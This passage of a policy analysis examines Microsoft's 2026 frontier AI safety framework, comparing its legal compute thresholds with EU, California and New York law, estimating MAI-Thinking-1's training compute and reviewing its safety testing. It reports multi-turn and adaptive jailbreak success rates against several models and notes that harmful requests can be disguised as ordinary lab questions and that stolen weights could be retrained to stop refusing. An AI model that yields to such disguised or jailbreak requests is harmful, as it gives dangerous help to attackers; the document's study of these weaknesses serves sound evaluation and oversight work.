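| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | 1 January 2027 |

The EU figure comes from Article 51 of the AI Act. A general-purpose model above it is presumed to carry systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. The European Commission can also put a model below the figure in this category because of its capabilities. The Act has lighter duties for other general-purpose models, but "frontier model requirements" most naturally refers to the systemic-risk rules.

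Microsoft revised its framework in February 2026, before New York had settled the details of the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The governor signed the act on 19 December 2025 but did not sign its amendments until 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Legislators matched its definition of covered models to California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The law firm Alston & Bird gives the starting dates of both state laws.

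Under the fine-tuning rule, Microsoft must screen any existing model it trains further, whether its own or another company's, if the extra training uses more than a third of the compute used to train the base model. If an outside developer has not disclosed its compute, Microsoft assumes 10^25 FLOPs, which sets the threshold at about 3.3 × 10^24. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines use the same fraction to determine when a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's legal duties.

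Because the limit is a proportion of the compute used to train the original model, it allows more additional training for larger models. Read literally, it covers even a tiny model if Microsoft adds training that uses half the original compute. Yet Microsoft could use almost 10^26 FLOPs to fine-tune a model that originally took 3 × 10^26 without reaching the limit, although one of the laws might still cover the result.

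### Which models enter and leave

Larch, at 2 × 10^26 FLOPs, is in scope under both versions. The versions differ for smaller models, such as the hypothetical ones below. The results assume that the European Commission has not designated any of these models as a systemic risk.

| Model | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25 FLOPs, no frontier abilities expected, on sale in Europe | Out | In, under the EU threshold |
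| 8 × 10^25 in pre-training and 4 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning, no frontier abilities expected, US only | Out | In, because California counts the total |
| Outside model of 3 × 10^24, plus 1.5 × 10^24 of fine-tuning by Microsoft, no frontier abilities expected | Out | In, under the fine-tuning rule |
| 6 × 10^24, built to beat the best models at software engineering | In, because of its purpose | Out |
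| 5 × 10^25, built for frontier capabilities, US only | In, because of its purpose | Out, unless Microsoft brings it to the EU market |

The revision therefore covers more models based on their size but may leave out models that are unusually capable for their size. Legal thresholds are easier to check, since a regulator can ask for a compute total but would struggle to prove what Microsoft's staff expected of a model. But Microsoft had called the link between compute and performance imperfect, and its capability trigger compensated for that. Microsoft could have kept the trigger alongside the legal thresholds. It also dropped its promise to revisit the compute threshold as training methods improve, so any change to the legal thresholds is now up to legislators and regulators.

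Microsoft introduces the three laws with "such as", so the framework's scope can grow without another revision. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives 2027 as its starting date. The scope could also shrink. An executive order of 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). If the state laws no longer applied, a model trained and sold only in the United States could fall outside the framework even if Microsoft did not revise it.

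### What the laws make enforceable

The Seoul pledge set no penalty for a company that ignored its own framework. Under the New York State Senate's text, a large frontier developer must publish a framework and comply with it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include breaking the company's own framework and making materially false statements about compliance. If Microsoft released a covered model that it still rated high after mitigation, New York could sue it for breaking a promise that had been voluntary in 2024.

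These duties apply to a developer that has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 operations and whose group had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Microsoft easily meets the revenue test, so its obligations depend on the scale of the models it trains. A covered developer must also:

- report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury
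- publish summaries of its risk assessments, and of outsiders' part in them, when it releases a new frontier model
- send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models
- publish material changes to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days

California uses the same revenue test and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York's amendments cut its maximum penalties by 90%. These sums are small for Microsoft, so a public lawsuit might worry it more. The financial threat is stronger in the EU, where Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Commission fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

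The state laws still let the company decide most of what it commits to. A court can more easily establish that Microsoft missed a deadline than that it failed to mitigate a risk "sufficiently", which gives companies a reason to promise less. Microsoft has already removed its promise to carry out a deeper assessment every six months. If it had kept that promise, missing an assessment of a covered model could have been a violation once New York's law applied.

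Microsoft's framework may need more work on some subjects that New York law requires it to cover. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's or user's control, and a framework must describe in detail how the company defines and assesses its risk thresholds. Microsoft's appendix addresses loss of control only by describing research in progress. The law also requires the company to explain how it manages risks from using its own frontier models internally, a subject the 2026 version does not discuss separately.

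New York opened the act's registration portal on 10 November 2026, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Developers have until 1 January 2027 to register.

### Later versions

The February 2026 version appears to be the latest, since Microsoft still linked to it in its September transparency report. That month, Microsoft AI, the company's in-house model developer, opened a public consultation on a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026). Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the 37-page draft concerns human control over advanced AI and is meant to guide model development from 2027. The draft code is separate from the framework, which is due for its next review by February 2027.

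## Whether the framework governs Microsoft's MAI models

Under the 2026 version's rule for which models Microsoft screens, an MAI model is in scope only if a frontier AI law covers it or Microsoft fine-tunes it heavily enough. The appendix also describes a framework that "governs first party frontier model development at Microsoft". The MAI models are the obvious candidates for that description because Microsoft builds them itself, but the phrase appears only in the notes on loss of control and harmful manipulation, not in the screening rule.

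### Models that Microsoft sells but did not build

The screening rule seems to cover only models that Microsoft develops, although it refers to "any model" that falls under the frontier laws. Read literally, that phrase would include OpenAI's largest models, which Microsoft sells to its customers. But Microsoft promises to screen models during pre-training, which only their developer can do, and it describes the models it assesses as "Microsoft's most advanced AI models". The framework explicitly includes other companies' models only in its fine-tuning rule, which would be largely redundant if their frontier models were already in scope.

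On the narrower reading, an OpenAI model that Microsoft sells unchanged receives no leading indicator assessment or risk rating under the framework. It instead falls under Microsoft's broader AI governance programme, which covers every model the company develops or deploys.

One practical argument for this division is that OpenAI can test a model throughout its training and has its own safety framework, so a second full assessment might add little. But the division leaves Microsoft's customers relying on another company's judgement about the most severe risks. Before the Seoul pledge, Microsoft reviewed OpenAI's frontier models through the two companies' joint Deployment Safety Board. The framework's 2026 version doesn't mention the board or any successor.

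### The training compute of MAI-Thinking-1

MAI-1-preview, an early in-house language model, appeared in August 2025, when Microsoft still used the triggers in the framework's 2025 version. The legal thresholds had replaced those triggers by the time MAI-Thinking-1 appeared in June 2026.

MAI-Thinking-1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. Microsoft AI's technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1*, gives enough detail to estimate the model's training compute. The underlying model, MAI-Base-1, has nearly a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) but uses only 34.7 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). Microsoft AI trained it on 30 trillion tokens in the main phase and 3.55 trillion in a later phase that emphasised science, mathematics and code.

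A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. The total is 6 × 34.7 billion × 33.55 trillion, or about 7 × 10^24 FLOPs, which is 70% of the EU threshold and 7% of the American ones.

The hardware figures support this estimate. According to the web notes *mai 1*, the main phase of training took 459 hours of productive time on 8,192 Nvidia GPUs. Microsoft AI rates each chip at 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second and kept more than 20% of that capacity doing useful work. At exactly 20%, the main phase comes to about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOPs, compared with 6.2 × 10^24 by the rule of thumb.

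Neither estimate includes reinforcement learning, which Microsoft AI used to train three specialist models before combining them. One was for science and mathematics, one for coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. This stage could push the total over the EU threshold, which is only about 3 × 10^24 FLOPs away. The framework's fine-tuning rule sets an even lower limit, if Microsoft counts reinforcement learning on its own base model as fine-tuning.

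| Rule | Limit | What reinforcement learning would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Framework's fine-tuning rule | One third of the base model's compute | More than 2.3 × 10^24 FLOPs |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOPs in total | More than 3.0 × 10^24 FLOPs |
| California and New York | 10^26 operations in total | More than 9.3 × 10^25 FLOPs |

The American figure is out of reach because it would require 13 times as much compute as the earlier training, but the other two are within reach. The largest reinforcement learning job used 4,096 GPUs to generate the model's attempts at problems and 768 to update the model, according to *mai 1*. If all these GPUs ran at 20% utilisation, the job would pass the fine-tuning limit in about 11 days and the EU threshold in about 14. Generating text usually uses GPUs less efficiently than training does, so the real times would be longer. If only the 768 GPUs that updated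 the model count, the job would take about 70 days to pass the fine-tuning limit and 91 to pass the EU threshold.

Microsoft had at most about ten weeks for this stage before the first release. Its *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a disclosure for the EU market, says that training began in March 2026 and gives 2 June as the release date. Whether the model crossed either threshold may therefore depend on whether the compute used to generate its attempts counts as training compute.

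Microsoft released MAI-Thinking-1 in June but did not place it on the EU market until 12 August, so for the first ten weeks it had little reason to treat the model as covered on the basis of the lower EU threshold. Microsoft also lists training data collected as late as July 2026. If that date is correct, the company trained the model further between the two releases, which would add to its total training compute. However, the model card gives July 2025 as the training cut-off. The EU requires a data summary for every general-purpose model, so publishing one does not show whether Microsoft considers this model a systemic risk.

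The default limit in the fine-tuning rule for outside models, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOPs, is almost half the estimated compute used to train MAI-Base-1 from scratch.

### What Microsoft AI tested before release

Most of Microsoft AI's safety testing on MAI-Thinking-1 examined whether the model would refuse harmful requests. Microsoft AI's own red team ran fifteen rounds during development and tried more than 2,170 scenarios across 25 policy categories. In each scenario, a tester pursued a forbidden goal over five to ten turns, since a model that refuses at first may comply later. Microsoft AI used the failures to retrain the model. The overall success rate of attacks in its priority categories fell by roughly 22% between the version before these fixes and the final candidate.

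Microsoft AI also built an automated test of about 9,500 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. It ran the same test on three rival models. The figures show the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Type of attack | MAI-Thinking-1 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single change to the request | 4.4% | 7.0% | 3.0% | 5.7% |
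| Several changes combined | 17.6% | 13.9% | 17.4% | 15.0% |
| Attacks that adapt to the model's replies | 26.8% | 32.3% | 25.1% | 26.4% |

MAI-Thinking-1 performs about as well as its rivals, doing better than GPT-5.4 on two types of attack and worse on the third. The rivals' scores include the effect of any safety filters their providers run around the model. More than a quarter of the adaptive attacks succeeded against MAI-Thinking-1, so its refusals hinder a persistent attacker but do not reliably stop one.

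In a separate test, Microsoft AI measured how often MAI-Thinking-1 handled sensitive requests safely and how often it refused harmless ones. The model did better than Sonnet 4.6 in five of eight categories, and one of its largest gains was on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Microsoft's company-wide AI Red Team and outside vendors tested the model independently, focusing on automated attacks, misuse of code, mental health and languages other than English. They found that the model refused less consistently in several less widely used languages, and Microsoft AI closed much of that gap with more training data.

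The internal red team did not test the model while it was using tools. This omission is significant because Microsoft sells the model for agentic coding, in which it edits files, runs tests and recovers from its own mistakes. Two of the capabilities the framework tracks, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy, also depend heavily on how well a model can use tools.

### Why refusals cannot stand in for uplift tests

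Microsoft AI wrote that structured dangerous-capability and uplift evaluations were "out of scope for this release". A deeper capability assessment depends on these tests. An uplift test measures how much a model's answers to harmful questions would help the person asking, whereas a refusal test measures only whether the model will answer.

Suppose two models each refuse 95 out of 100 questions about making a pathogen more dangerous. One can provide only textbook information, while the other can identify the step that went wrong in a failed experiment. Their refusal rates are the same, but the second model's five answers are far more dangerous. An attacker could also disguise the work as a series of ordinary laboratory questions, which a well-behaved model should answer.

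Refusal tests show almost nothing about the danger from a model's autonomy. That danger depends on how much work the model can complete unaided, and the model has no reason to refuse a request to fix a large program. An evaluator has to give the model long tasks and see how far it gets.

Under the framework, refusals can lower a model's weapons rating after safeguards. But the rating before safeguards determines how well Microsoft protects the weights from theft, and a thief could train the model to stop refusing.

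Microsoft does not seem to have lacked people who could run such tests, since it was already working with outside specialists in severe risks.

### Outside the framework, or screened without a published result

Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card*, the product description for customers, contains no risk rating and does not mention the framework. It refers readers to the technical report for safety information. The report's table of contents lists safety evaluation and red teaming, but not the framework or a risk classification. The EU data summary doesn't mention the framework either.

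One explanation is that MAI-Thinking-1 fell outside the framework. Its pre-training compute was below every legal threshold, and it was not on the EU market when first released. If Microsoft did not count reinforcement learning as fine-tuning, or used less than 2.3 × 10^24 FLOPs for it, the framework's 2026 version did not require a screen.

The alternative is that Microsoft did screen the model and found no frontier capabilities. The published results would make that a reasonable finding. Microsoft AI measured how well several base models predicted unseen text in four areas, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a larger Chinese model, beat MAI-Base-1 in all of them. Human raters compared the finished model with two of Anthropic's:

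- Against Sonnet 4.6, they preferred MAI-Thinking-1 in 49% of comparisons and Sonnet in 45%.
- Against Opus 4.6, they preferred MAI-Thinking-1 in 43% and Opus in 52%.

These results indicate a strong mid-sized model, and Microsoft calls it "medium-sized" in the model card. Under the 2025 definition of frontier capabilities, its assessment would probably have ended at the first screen, so Microsoft would have had no rating to publish.

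A third possibility is that Microsoft carried out a deeper assessment and withheld the rating, though this is harder to reconcile with the statement about uplift tests. That statement appears in the account of independent red teaming, so it may apply only to that work, and another team may have done the capability tests. But "for this release" more naturally refers to the model as a whole. Microsoft should also have published any rating it assigned, because in the 2026 version it promises to make each model's risk classification public.

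The first explanation fits the figures best, though the published evidence does not rule out the second. Microsoft could settle the matter by adding a sentence to the model card saying whether it had screened the model and what the result was. The framework requires Microsoft to publish information about "relevant evaluations", but it does not clearly require the company to announce that a model was out of scope or had passed the first screen.

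### Larger and more specialised models since June

The compute argument is much weaker for Microsoft's next base model. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2* reports that the company trained MAI-Base-2 on 16,000 GPUs for 38 days in August and September 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, with 80 billion active at a time, and Microsoft plans to build its next generation of models on it.

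At the same 20% utilisation, that run comes to about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOPs, well above the EU threshold of 10^25. The total would fall below the threshold only if utilisation were under 8%, and would reach 10^26 only if it were above 76%. If Microsoft brings MAI-Base-2 or a product based on it to the EU market, the framework requires a leading indicator assessment. The first screen is scheduled for pre-training, which is already over.

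A product sold only in the United States could still be out of scope. Microsoft could fine-tune MAI-Base-2 with up to about 8.8 × 10^24 FLOPs, more than it used to train MAI-Base-1, without triggering the fine-tuning rule.

MAI-Base-2 also shows how quickly a compute threshold can become outdated. Microsoft says the model is between 6.3 and 12.7 times as compute-efficient as MAI-Base-1, according to Le Monde Informatique. If those gains held at a smaller scale, a model trained by the new methods with 9 × 10^24 FLOPs, which is below the EU threshold, would match one trained by the old methods with between 5.7 × 10^25 and 1.1 × 10^26.

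The new base model is close to the frontier, at least at predicting text. *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, gave its score on an OpenAI test as 0.819, where lower is better, and placed it "in the same ballpark" as the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and OpenAI's newest models scored below 0.8. Suleyman was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that laboratories report this measure and agree on limits they would not pass until safety monitoring caught up. Microsoft's framework contains no such limit. The score measures general predictive ability, so it cannot replace a test for weapons or hacking skill.

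Microsoft AI released seven more models on 17 November 2026. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) puts the coding quality of MAI Code 2 at 98% of GPT-6.1 Sol's. Another of the models, MAI Cyber 2 Flash, is more directly relevant to the framework because it specialises in cybersecurity. Microsoft AI reports that the model beat GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's leading models, on the CyberGymE2E benchmark at less than 2% of the cost per task.

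Microsoft markets MAI Cyber 2 Flash for defence, but attackers can also use a model that finds software flaws. A high score on one benchmark is a good reason to check whether the model meets the framework's description of a high or critical risk, but does not show that it does. The capability trigger in the 2025 version could have required Microsoft to check, but under the 2026 version strong results on security tasks do not by themselves bring the model into scope.

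### The draft code of conduct

Microsoft AI is also preparing rules specifically for its own models. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026), which announces a consultation on the draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, presents the draft as a code for MAI models. The model card for MAI-Thinking-1 already refers to related principles, under which advanced AI should "serve people and organizations, not replace them".

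The draft code concerns human control over AI, while the framework covers the measurement of dangerous abilities. A model trained to accept correction and respect its users' intentions could still give dangerous help to someone who disguised a request, so Microsoft would need uplift tests even with the code. The code could help most with loss of control, for which the framework still has no thresholds. The code is not due to guide development until 2027, too late for MAI-Thinking-1 and the pre-training of MAI-Base-2.
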